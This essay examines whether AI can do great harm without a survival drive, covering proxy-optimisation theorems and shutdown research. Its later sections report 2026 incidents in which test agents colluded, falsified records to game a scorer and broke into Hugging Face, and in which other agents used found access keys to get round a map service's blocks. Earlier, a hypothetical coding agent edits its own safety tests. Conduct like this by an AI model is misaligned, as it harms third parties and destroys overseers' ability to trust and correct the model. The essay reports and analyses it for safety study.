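# Harm from AI Without a Survival Drive or a Body

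## The argument and the terms it uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) system might do great harm without having a body or any wish to stay alive. This idea is a starting point for much of AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. It differs from the familiar picture in films and headlines, in which a robot becomes conscious, turns on its makers and fights anyone who tries to switch it off.

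*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, argues that AI could be dangerous without consciousness, malice or a robot body. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same damage whether or not it is conscious. On malice, the institute writes, "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence." People who build a dam flood the anthill in the valley without hating ants, and a system that is very good at reaching its goals could treat people the same way if its goals differ from theirs (the field calls such a system misaligned). The institute says that a misaligned superhuman system would need only an internet connection to cause harm. It might use the connection to outsmart financial markets, or to pay and manipulate people who don't know what they are working for.

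The institute wrote this for general readers and asserts more than it argues. Its list of mistakes also omits survival. An argument against evil robots doesn't address robots that want to live, since a mouse has a strong drive to stay alive without any malice.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the core of this argument decades earlier. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody can train a machine on a series of real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what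 the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also gives the example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner before he realizes he should have stopped it six months earlier.

No machine in these cases resists being turned off. The factory owner could halt the line at any time, but he doesn't learn soon enough that he should. Wiener attributed much of the danger to this delay, because a machine that works faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone sees a reason to turn it off. He advised making sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

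The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known short statement of the idea in October 2015, in written answers to Reddit users that Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He illustrated it with the same anthill. When a reader asked whether an AI would have the will to survive that evolution gave to living things, Hawking replied that a designed AI could in principle have any drives or goals, but that an extremely intelligent one would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources as a step towards its other goals. Whether this undercuts the argument that an AI could do harm without a survival drive depends on what "drive" means.

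### Goals, drives and means

Many people use "goal" only for beings that feel and intend, so the word needs defining before "drive" does. Here it means an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system feels or understands anything. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose flight is most simply explained by saying that it has the goal of hitting its target. Denying that machines can have goals would not make the missile less dangerous to someone it was chasing.

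Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, had already defined purpose in this way, as behaviour that an observer can interpret as directed to some final condition. By this definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose because signals from the target correct its course, while a clock does not because its orderly movement leads to no final condition. They admitted that the definition was rather vague, but it suggests a practical check, which is to move the target and see whether the behaviour follows.

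A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps to reach something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built his account of machine motivation on this distinction. A *survival drive* is a tendency to keep oneself going for its own sake, as animals have. The much wider term *self-preserving behaviour* covers any behaviour that keeps a system running or unchanged, whatever the cause. *Shutdown resistance* is behaviour that prevents or delays a system's shutdown when people want it off.

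A machine can protect itself without having a survival drive. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) imagined a chess robot whose only final goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that always picks the plan with the most expected wins will protect its plug, even though it places no value on its own existence. If a replacement were certain to win more games, the robot would let itself be unplugged, unlike an animal with a survival drive.

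Omohundro (2008), *The Basic AI Drives*, calls such tendencies "drives", but uses the word to mean only a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests a felt urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Hawking cited Omohundro by name, so the "drive to survive" he expected is an instrumental goal, and his two answers are consistent.

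Bostrom used the term *instrumental convergence* for the general claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. He included survival only for agents whose final goals extend some way into the future. A system's *horizon* is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its choices. A chess robot that considers only the next move has little reason to stop someone from unplugging it.

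Designers can also deliberately build in self-preserving behaviour. The Future of Life Institute points out in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the makers of autonomous weapons would want them to be very hard to turn off, so that an enemy could not disable them.

Wiener's war game and bottle count are both *proxy objectives*, measurable targets that people train or tell a system to pursue as stand-ins for what they want.

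The remaining terms describe how harm happens. *Direct action* is harm that a system does itself, physically or digitally, with no human decision in between. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers and wipes the records acts directly, though it has no body. *Influence as a means* is changing what people believe or do in order to complete a task, as when a program talks a clerk into giving up a password. *Influence as a by-product* is changing people without aiming to, as a result of optimising something else. A news feed that selects for clicks might make its readers angrier, though it isn't optimised to anger them. A criminal who asks a model for help with malware fits none of these terms, and his case is called *misuse*, because he had decided what to do before he asked.

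### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the systems now in dispute are language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the method behind them, deep learning, as adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections in a large network of simple units. Developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and have it predict what comes next. After each error, an algorithm shifts the weights to make the right continuation a little more likely. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. In a later stage, post-training, developers reward answers that human raters prefer or solutions that pass an automatic check. The score is a proxy objective, and the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. To turn the model into an agent, developers run it in a loop, inside a program that gives it a task and a list of tools,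 such as a browser, a command line or an email account. When the model produces text that calls a tool, the program carries out the call and adds the result to what the model reads next, repeating this until the task ends. A system that outputs only text can therefore alter files, spend money or write to strangers.

### Two theses that are easy to confuse

The argument that AI can be dangerous without resembling a film robot contains two claims. Thesis A is that great harm does not require a survival drive. Thesis B is that AI does the most serious harm through people, by affecting their beliefs, choices and institutions. People often make both claims together because each is a reason to reject the film robot as the model of dangerous AI, but either could be true without the other, as four imaginary cases show.

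| | Harm by direct action | Harm through influence on people |
|---|---|---|
| **No survival drive** | A system in charge of a climate-engineering project wrecks ecosystems while meeting its temperature target | A news feed that selects for clicks sets a country's citizens against each other |
| **Survival drive** | The film robot kills the engineers who come to switch it off | A machine that values its own existence persuades a government to protect it and to silence its critics |

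Either thesis can be true without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If the climate disaster is the worst thing AI ever does, A is true and B is false. If only machines with a survival drive ever do great harm, and they do it by persuading governments, B is true and A is false. Both are true if the worst case is the news feed, and both are false if the only dangerous machine is the film robot. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued that machines need not inherit the survival drive that evolution gave to animals, which bears on A. The historian Yuval Noah Harari's 2023 essay on AI's command of language bears mainly on B.

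Thesis A rests on four premises:

1. A system can have a goal in the thin sense without valuing its own existence.
2. The outcome it steers towards can differ from what people want.
3. A capable enough system can pursue that outcome so far that the difference does great harm.
4. People may fail to stop it in time, for reasons other than a survival drive.

Premise 1 holds as a general statement, since the missile satisfies it, but people disagree about how far it describes today's models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (April 2025) separated what a model is able to do from how far it uses those abilities towards a given goal, and found that most models were not fully goal-directed. Newer models may differ. The finding is also about degree, and a system that only partly applies its abilities to a goal still has that goal.

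Premise 2 faces a more basic objection. Gizmodo reported the researcher Richard Loosemore's argument that if an AI knew its destructive plan came from a design error and carried on regardless, it would have been contradicting itself like that all its life and would be too stupid to be dangerous. Peter McIntyre and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, disagreed, arguing that AIs are largely bound by their programming. They seem to be right. Knowing where a goal came from doesn't remove it, just as people who read about the evolutionary origins of a sweet tooth can still want cake. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* makes the general point that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

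Philosophers can still object by appealing to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) tests the framework against this view, among other things. If there are such facts, and if understanding them moves one to act on them, a very intelligent system might come to behave well. Bostrom answers that a system could be superb at planning and prediction but lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. His thesis concerns only what is possible, which is enough for premise 2. It doesn't establish how often such a mismatch would occur or, as he notes, how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal.

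Whether Premise 3 is true depends partly on when it is assessed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report used evidence published before December 2025, so an assessment of the premise must also include what agents did in 2026. Harm can also be great while being much less severe than a permanent loss of control.

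The disagreement over survival is about premise 4. If people notice the harm and try to switch the system off, a system that does nothing to protect itself will stop. Wiener replies that people may notice too late, and Omohundro that the system may resist in order to complete its task. If Omohundro is right, A holds only in its exact wording, because the dangerous machine has no survival drive but behaves much as if it had one when people try to switch it off.

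Thesis B has a different structure:

1. AI systems can change what people believe and do, as a means or as a by-product.
2. People and their institutions control most of what can do great harm, such as armies, laboratories, money and law.
3. People may fail to notice or correct the change, because it affects the judgement they would use to correct it.
4. The harm that comes by this route is greater than the harm AI could do by direct action.

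Few people deny premise 1, though the scale of what it describes is an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. Premise 2 is true for now, but becomes less true with each decision that people hand to machines. Using an army of autonomous weapons, for example, requires persuading fewer people than using an army of soldiers.

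Premise 3 has some early support. The same experts cite signs that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. This evidence falls far short of showing that a whole society with a free press, courts and rival AI systems could lose the ability to correct itself.

Premise 4 is the most disputed, and it makes B a claim about the *most* serious harm. It requires comparing the harm AI can do through people with the harm it can do directly, which is also a significant threat. In one competition that the experts describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Without premise 4, the argument supports only the weaker thesis that AI can do very serious harm through people, which someone can accept while still fearing cyberattacks more.

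## Why being good at a task can be enough to cause harm

Thesis A depends heavily on its third premise, that a capable system can pursue the wrong outcome far enough to do great harm. The main argument for this premise is about optimisation in general, so it applies to any system that searches for the best way to reach a target.

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimises a function of many variables when its objective depends on only some of them. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat.

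Something left out of an AI system's objective is at risk when it competes with the target for time, money, space or energy, or gets in its way. For example, software that plans deliveries can fit more in by cutting the drivers' rest, because rest takes up hours that could go to deliveries. Repainting the vans wouldn't help it make more deliveries, so their colour isn't at risk in the same way, even if the objective doesn't mention it.

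### A worked example

Suppose a delivery company has ten units of effort to split between deliveries, x, and driver rest, y, so that x + y = 10. The true value of a split to the company is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The company counts only deliveries, so it tells its planning software to maximise √x alone. At the start, x is 3.

| Deliveries (x) | Rest (y) | Proxy (√x) | True value (√x + √y) |
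|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from x = 3 to x = 5 raises both the proxy and the true value, as the company hoped. Beyond x = 5, the proxy keeps rising but the true value falls, returning at x = 7 to its level at x = 3. The last unit of x adds 0.16 to the proxy and reduces the value from rest by 1.00. The software still chooses x = 10, because the proxy is highest there.

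Suppose the software writes a single rota, the company deletes the software that evening, and the drivers start following the rota the next morning. The software would still choose the same rota, because the deletion changes neither the proxy nor the available splits. A survival drive would add nothing to the explanation of why the drivers get no rest.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, generalises Russell's point. Its page *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* claims that the best solution to any problem tends to lie at the extremes. This seems too strong. In this example, the best split for the company is in the middle of the table, because the true value counts both things and each has diminishing returns. The split at the edge looks best on the proxy because the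 proxy leaves out rest.

### The proxy theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about, and assume that people are better off whenever any attribute rises. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. A robot receives a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes. The proxy never changes, and the robot keeps improving its score until it reaches the highest attainable value, or indefinitely if there is none.

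The paper's first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute falls to its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy, so it wouldn't have finished optimising. The same thing happens to rest in the delivery example.

The company's loss has a floor, though, since the true value never falls below 3.16. The second theorem gives conditions under which there is no floor, so that for any level of utility one cares to name, however low, the robot eventually leaves people at or below it. There are two conditions:

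- Changing the world too far in any direction makes it either physically impossible or worse than the level named. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Among all the feasible states that give people at least a chosen level of utility, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an attribute the proxy omits and use the resources this frees to raise the score further. The new state must be below the chosen level of utility, because its score is higher than that of any state at or above that level. A robot that pushes its score towards the maximum must therefore end up below that level.

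The delivery company doesn't meet the second condition, since rest cannot fall below zero and losing all of it does limited harm. Few real harms are unlimited either. In practice, "arbitrarily low" probably means that things get as bad as the omitted attribute allows, which for human health or a stable climate is very bad.

The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops and that nobody revises its objective. A robot that stopped at x = 5 would have helped the company, and so would one that could move only two units of effort. Much of the disagreement about thesis A is over how closely real systems will match these assumptions.

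### Why more capability can make things worse

The delivery example suggests that a weak optimiser can be useful where a strong one with the same objective is harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) turns this idea into a set of theorems about objectives that reward outcomes and ignore how the system brought them about. Developers have a good reason to use such objectives, which let them reward a result without knowing how to achieve it.

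The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome whose value to people falls below some threshold between two baselines. The first is the value people get from a system that knows nothing about the world or what they want. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, would fall over, which is useless but does little damage. The second is the value they get from a highly capable system that optimises an objective unrelated to what they want. This could be far worse, since the system might rearrange the world into something they wouldn't recognise.

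The main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance, averaged over the environments a capable system might face, that it could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D grows roughly with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. Dividing by p makes the total much larger, because most safe outcomes on a list will turn out to be unattainable, so the list needs many alternatives. For an agent that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues guess that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

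The paper illustrates the result with a coding agent at an electricity company. The agent's objective rewards fewer outages and good results on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes, and the grid is left at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, because it would struggle to get a single code change accepted.

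Nothing in the theorem refers to the agent's survival, so within its limits it supports thesis A well. Its weakest assumption is that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This isn't true of people's preferences, since someone who learns that a blackout in Leeds would be bad can work out that a blackout in Bradford would be too. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether the results cover models that developers train, freeze and then deploy, as they do with most current systems.

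The paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, a system can do better than the harmless baseline even when its objective contains very little information about what people want, provided something limits how hard it optimises that objective. In practice, developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. These limits also reduce how much good the system can do.

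### Hard cases for thesis A

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes a machine that people ask to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives the whole population tumours, because testing treatments on everyone at once is the fastest way to find one that works. As in the delivery example, the objective leaves out something important, in this case the health of the test subjects, but the harm is on a much larger scale.

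The plan doesn't come from a survival drive, but it takes time, and people would presumably try to stop it once they noticed. The machine could finish only if they acted too slowly or if it prevented them from switching it off. The example therefore supports the first three premises of thesis A but doesn't settle the fourth.

Popular versions of this argument often also leave out systems that accept being switched off. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* imagines a very powerful spam filter that decides to shut down the internet or kill all the spammers. It says such an AI would lie about its intentions while it was weak, because it could never reach its goals if someone turned it off. The AI in this example has no survival drive, but it still tries to avoid being switched off.

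A system that acts once avoids this problem, since it no longer exists when the harm occurs. The harm it can do depends on what its one decision sets in motion and whether people can reverse it. If it writes a bad staff rota, a manager can replace it, but if it opens the gates of a dam, nobody can put the released water back. A system that acts once seems to me the clearest case for thesis A, because it rules out self-preservation both as a drive and as a means.

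A system that acts only once may still deceive people, because it may take distant consequences into account. If its target is the number of deliveries over a whole year, it will score higher with a rota that the manager doesn't cancel. It might therefore protect its plan by choosing a rota that hides the harm to the drivers, even though it has no future of its own to protect.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

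The most extreme test is an agent with the opposite of a survival drive. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers would put obstacles in the agent's way and remove them when it had done useful work. For example, they might lock the off button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the agent access in exchange for completing tasks. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, so the button would also work as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

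The worry is that the agent might find it easier to make people switch it off than to do the work. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures instead. An agent with hacking skills might frighten people into switching it off. In their notes, they also mention much worse possibilities. An agent with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. An agent that believed it was identical to all its copies might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none of them survived.

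Goldstein and Robinson don't think this defeats the proposal. If the agent misbehaves to get itself shut down, people can shut it down, adjust its environment and try again. They could also make misbehaviour trigger only a slow shutdown, in which the agent loses most of its computing power but stays just short of its goal. If it tried to overpower people before pressing the button, they could let it press the button.

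These replies work well for the disturbing pictures, because shutting the agent down would satisfy both the agent and the people who want the harm to stop. They don't help with the bomb, where the harm and the shutdown happen together. Even an agent that wants to stop existing could therefore do great harm in the process. How much harm to expect also depends on the agent's goal, since this agent has no use for people's resources once it is off, while the delivery software would use every hour it could get.

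Even this agent might protect itself in one sense. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. An agent that sought only a temporary shutdown might set up cyber defences first, so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off.

### Would a capable system understand what people meant?

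Many people find these examples silly, because a system clever enough to cure cancer would surely know that nobody wanted tumours. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the most developed version of this objection in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They discuss agents that are built around a language model and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences.

Researchers tried to teach a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the bottom of the red brick, and it learned to flip the brick over instead of stacking it. With a language agent, the designer would write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the agent would not treat flipping the brick as success. The designer would no longer have to turn the goal into a formula, so there would be one less chance to specify it incorrectly.

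Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this greatly reduces the danger. They start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI if people build human-level AI. The figure falls to 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how much weight one gives their argument. These numbers only illustrate the argument, because they depend on how far one chooses to cut each of Carlsmith's probabilities.

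The objection counts against the independence assumption that Marklund and colleagues make. A model trained on a large share of what people have written has a great deal of information about what they want, so current language models are not much like the genie who takes every wish literally.

But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were writing about agents built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and they recommended these over agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Developers have since combined the two approaches in post-training, so an agent that takes instructions in plain English has also been trained extensively to raise a score. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of coding agents that changed the tests meant to check their work, and rewriting a test so that bad code passes must take a fairly good understanding of what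 the test was for.

This is why understanding an intention differs from being motivated by it. The Conversation says of the spam filter: "Its motivation is its programming, not what the programming should have been." That fits a machine with a hand-written goal better than it fits a language model, which developers train to do what people mean. A trained model's motivation depends on what the training actually strengthened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which agents were supposed to learn to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the upper right corner during training, and the agents learned to go to that corner. A language model could similarly learn to get a high score instead of following people's intentions, and nobody would find out until the two required different actions.

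Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote both papers, and Robinson imagine an assistant sent to get milk from the corner store, which has run out. The assistant buys milk from another grocer, sells it to the corner store and buys it back. Goldstein and Robinson note that language models have some grasp of why this is wrong, but they don't think relying on common sense alone could ensure safety.

Understanding what a company wants would not always prevent harm. The company might really want as many deliveries as possible and not care about its drivers, in which case software that understood it perfectly would still produce the same rota.

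### When the off switch helps

A critic can accept all of this and still say that the harm has a limit, because people can switch off a system that doesn't care about its survival.

An AI without a survival drive isn't necessarily indifferent to being switched off, as Omohundro's chess robot illustrates. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Indifference requires an exact balance. If an agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, making the long run slightly better can lead it to resist shutdown, and making the short run slightly better can lead it to seek shutdown. Thornley also shows that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button.

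Even if designers do achieve indifference, the robot can still cause harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model to include an off switch. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and can leave the proxy alone, replace it or turn the robot off. Disaster is then no longer guaranteed. In the worst case, however, the robot destroys a huge amount of something people value for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately.

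The switch is more useful if the robot doesn't waste resources, meaning it gives up rest only when this produces more deliveries. People can then gain from a series of short runs if they keep updating the proxy to cover whatever they care about most at that point. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often they check. If it changes the world at a speed below ε and they check every δ units of time, the world changes by less than εδ between checks. This change must be small enough for the proxy and the true value to keep rising together.

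In the delivery example, suppose a manager reviews the rota every Friday. If the software moves one unit of effort a week, x reaches 5 after two weeks, and she should then tell it to start counting rest. If she misses that point, she has another two weeks before the company is worse off than at the start. If the software instead moves all seven units in the first week, the drivers have no rest by her first review. The switch still works just as well, but a driver may already have crashed.

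Frequent reviews help only if they show the harm. A manager who sees only the delivery count will see it improve every week. The agent at the electricity company poses a worse problem, because it edits the simulator that would have shown its operators the danger. Even when people can see the damage, they may not know which system to shut off. By its own account, OpenAI took about a week after an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

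Switching a system off also doesn't undo what it has already done. If the electricity company deleted its coding agent, the loosened safety thresholds would remain in the software and could still cause the blackout months later.

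## What AI agents were after in the incidents of 2026

The delivery software and the electricity company's coding agent are hypothetical examples. In 2026, real AI agents broke rules, and investigators could read what many of them wrote while doing it. If harm requires a survival drive, these records should contain signs of one.

Most of the evidence about motive comes from an agent's *chain of thought*, the working notes a model writes before it acts. These notes can be misleading, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that drive its behaviour. Saying that an agent believed or wanted something, like saying that it had a goal, implies nothing about whether it has feelings.

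### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of why they did it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

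OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route would count as a failure. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which they hadn't intended.

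OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and it asked for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend as a product. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had turned off that model's filters against hacking for the test.

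Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting those flags would have earned them a perfect score. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to get past it by swapping the target programs for easier ones, falsifying their records and interfering with the scoring.

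The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. The agents were looking in its private files for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract private files, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. About 700 agents took part, and by the next morning they had reached several private databases and code repositories. Then a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside them ended their runs, though the investigators don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

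### What the agents hoped to gain

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the notes of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every reason it found.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
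| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled about 60 agents as mainly after the scorer and about 30 as mainly after solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Staying switched on isn't among the reasons, but the third row fits instrumental convergence, since login details and infrastructure are useful for almost any goal.

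The agents' behavior supports the same reading. They kept working for days after they had the flag because they misunderstood the scorer and believed the flag alone wouldn't earn a pass. If they had been after the flag itself, they would have stopped once they had it. This suggests that they were after the pass, which was a proxy for the hacking skill that OpenAI wanted to measure.

Many of the agents also recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that it went beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, because it regarded this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Only three to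 six of them considered alerting a human, and none tried.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Press accounts of the attack said that some agents had accepted "permadeath", the video game term for a character's permanent death, for the good of the group. The investigators' report supports the general claim, because several agents crashed or ended their own runs in experiments that gave the others useful information. The word comes from one exchange in the report and is less dramatic in context.

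In that exchange, a coordinating agent asked a volunteer to take down its own target program to see whether an easier version would replace it. The coordinator told the volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted permadeath. If the experiment failed, the volunteer would have nothing left to break into and would almost certainly fail its task, so it was risking its chance of passing, not its existence. The volunteer agreed to the test. It believed its chance of passing was already poor, because it had seen the flag by an illegitimate route and expected the scorer to disqualify it.

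Other agents made similar calculations. One had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run early, but gave in to pressure from the others, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget. It then seems to have decided to honour an earlier promise to the group, although Wijk and colleagues aren't certain it went through with the experiment. A third agent had set up a device to collect information about the scorer for the others. It expected its own flag to pass, and it removed the device minutes before submitting because a malfunction could have made it fail the task.

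An agent with a strong survival drive would have tried to keep its run going whatever its score. These agents gave up their runs when they thought they had little left to gain, and the one that expected to pass protected its result. They resembled Omohundro's chess robot, whose goal is to win games and not to preserve itself, except that some of them gave up their runs to help other agents pass.

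The incidents don't show whether the agents would have accepted being switched off while they still had something to gain, because the report describes no case in which a person tried to stop an agent that knew about the attempt and could have resisted. It's also unclear what survival would mean for these agents. When a run ended, the underlying model remained intact and hundreds of copies kept running, so an agent that valued the survival of the model or the group could give up its run without losing what it valued.

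The agent that started the message board sent its research notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so the work continued beyond a single run. In its reasoning, the first agent treated the handover as a way to get the research finished, as one would expect if continuing was only a means of passing.

### How far to trust the findings

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the message board. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and it limited how many passages of the agents' notes the investigators could quote word for word.

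The report's agreed scope covered mainly the week of 7–13 July. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The report can therefore explain what the agents seemed to be pursuing that week much better than where those aims came from.

Agents also falsified some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, they disguised which command they had run or altered the results. Every forgery the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they couldn't rule out ones that were harder to detect. The forgeries concerned the agents' actions, and a search for agents doctoring their notes to fool the scorer found no cases. This makes the notes somewhat more credible as evidence of motive.

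A more serious weakness is that Wijk and colleagues relied for most of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

They also ran twelve systematic searches of the transcripts for behaviour such as helping other agents, deceiving people and evading security checks. None looked specifically for attempts to avoid being shut down. A survival motive could still have shown up when the model tagged the agents' reasons for joining, but it did this for only 100 agents. The evidence that the agents were after a pass is strong, but these limits make the evidence that none of them had a survival drive weaker.

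### A zoo entrance and someone else's test money

Another group of agents had the much more ordinary task of finding out which entrance most people use at Chengdu Zoo in China, and answering similar questions about parks, museums and hospitals. The answers were on Amap, Alibaba's map service. When Amap blocked their requests, the agents looked for ways around the block, including access keys they found in publicly available code.

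The agents ran on the cloud service of Tencent, one of Alibaba's rivals. The Indian Express's *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that Swarmchasers, an informal group of researchers, recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October 2026. Most of the attempts failed. Tencent said the agents belonged to tests of other companies' models and its review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that the agents did retrieve an answer for the zoo: 71% of Amap users arrive at the north gate.

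*Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*, by Thorbecke, recounts that the researchers invited a New York Times reporter to question the agents about their motives while the agents were still running. The agents replied that they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. Thorbecke concludes that AI systems don't need nefarious motives to cause chaos and "might just need a goal".

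The agents' answer is weak evidence by itself, because a model can give a plausible account of its motives whether or not it is true. The researchers had also misled the agents. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* explains that they used hidden website text to draw the agents into conversation, and that the text made false claims about the messaging service it advertised. The pattern of requests is more convincing, because for eleven days the agents responded to each obstacle by trying another way to get the same kind of map data.

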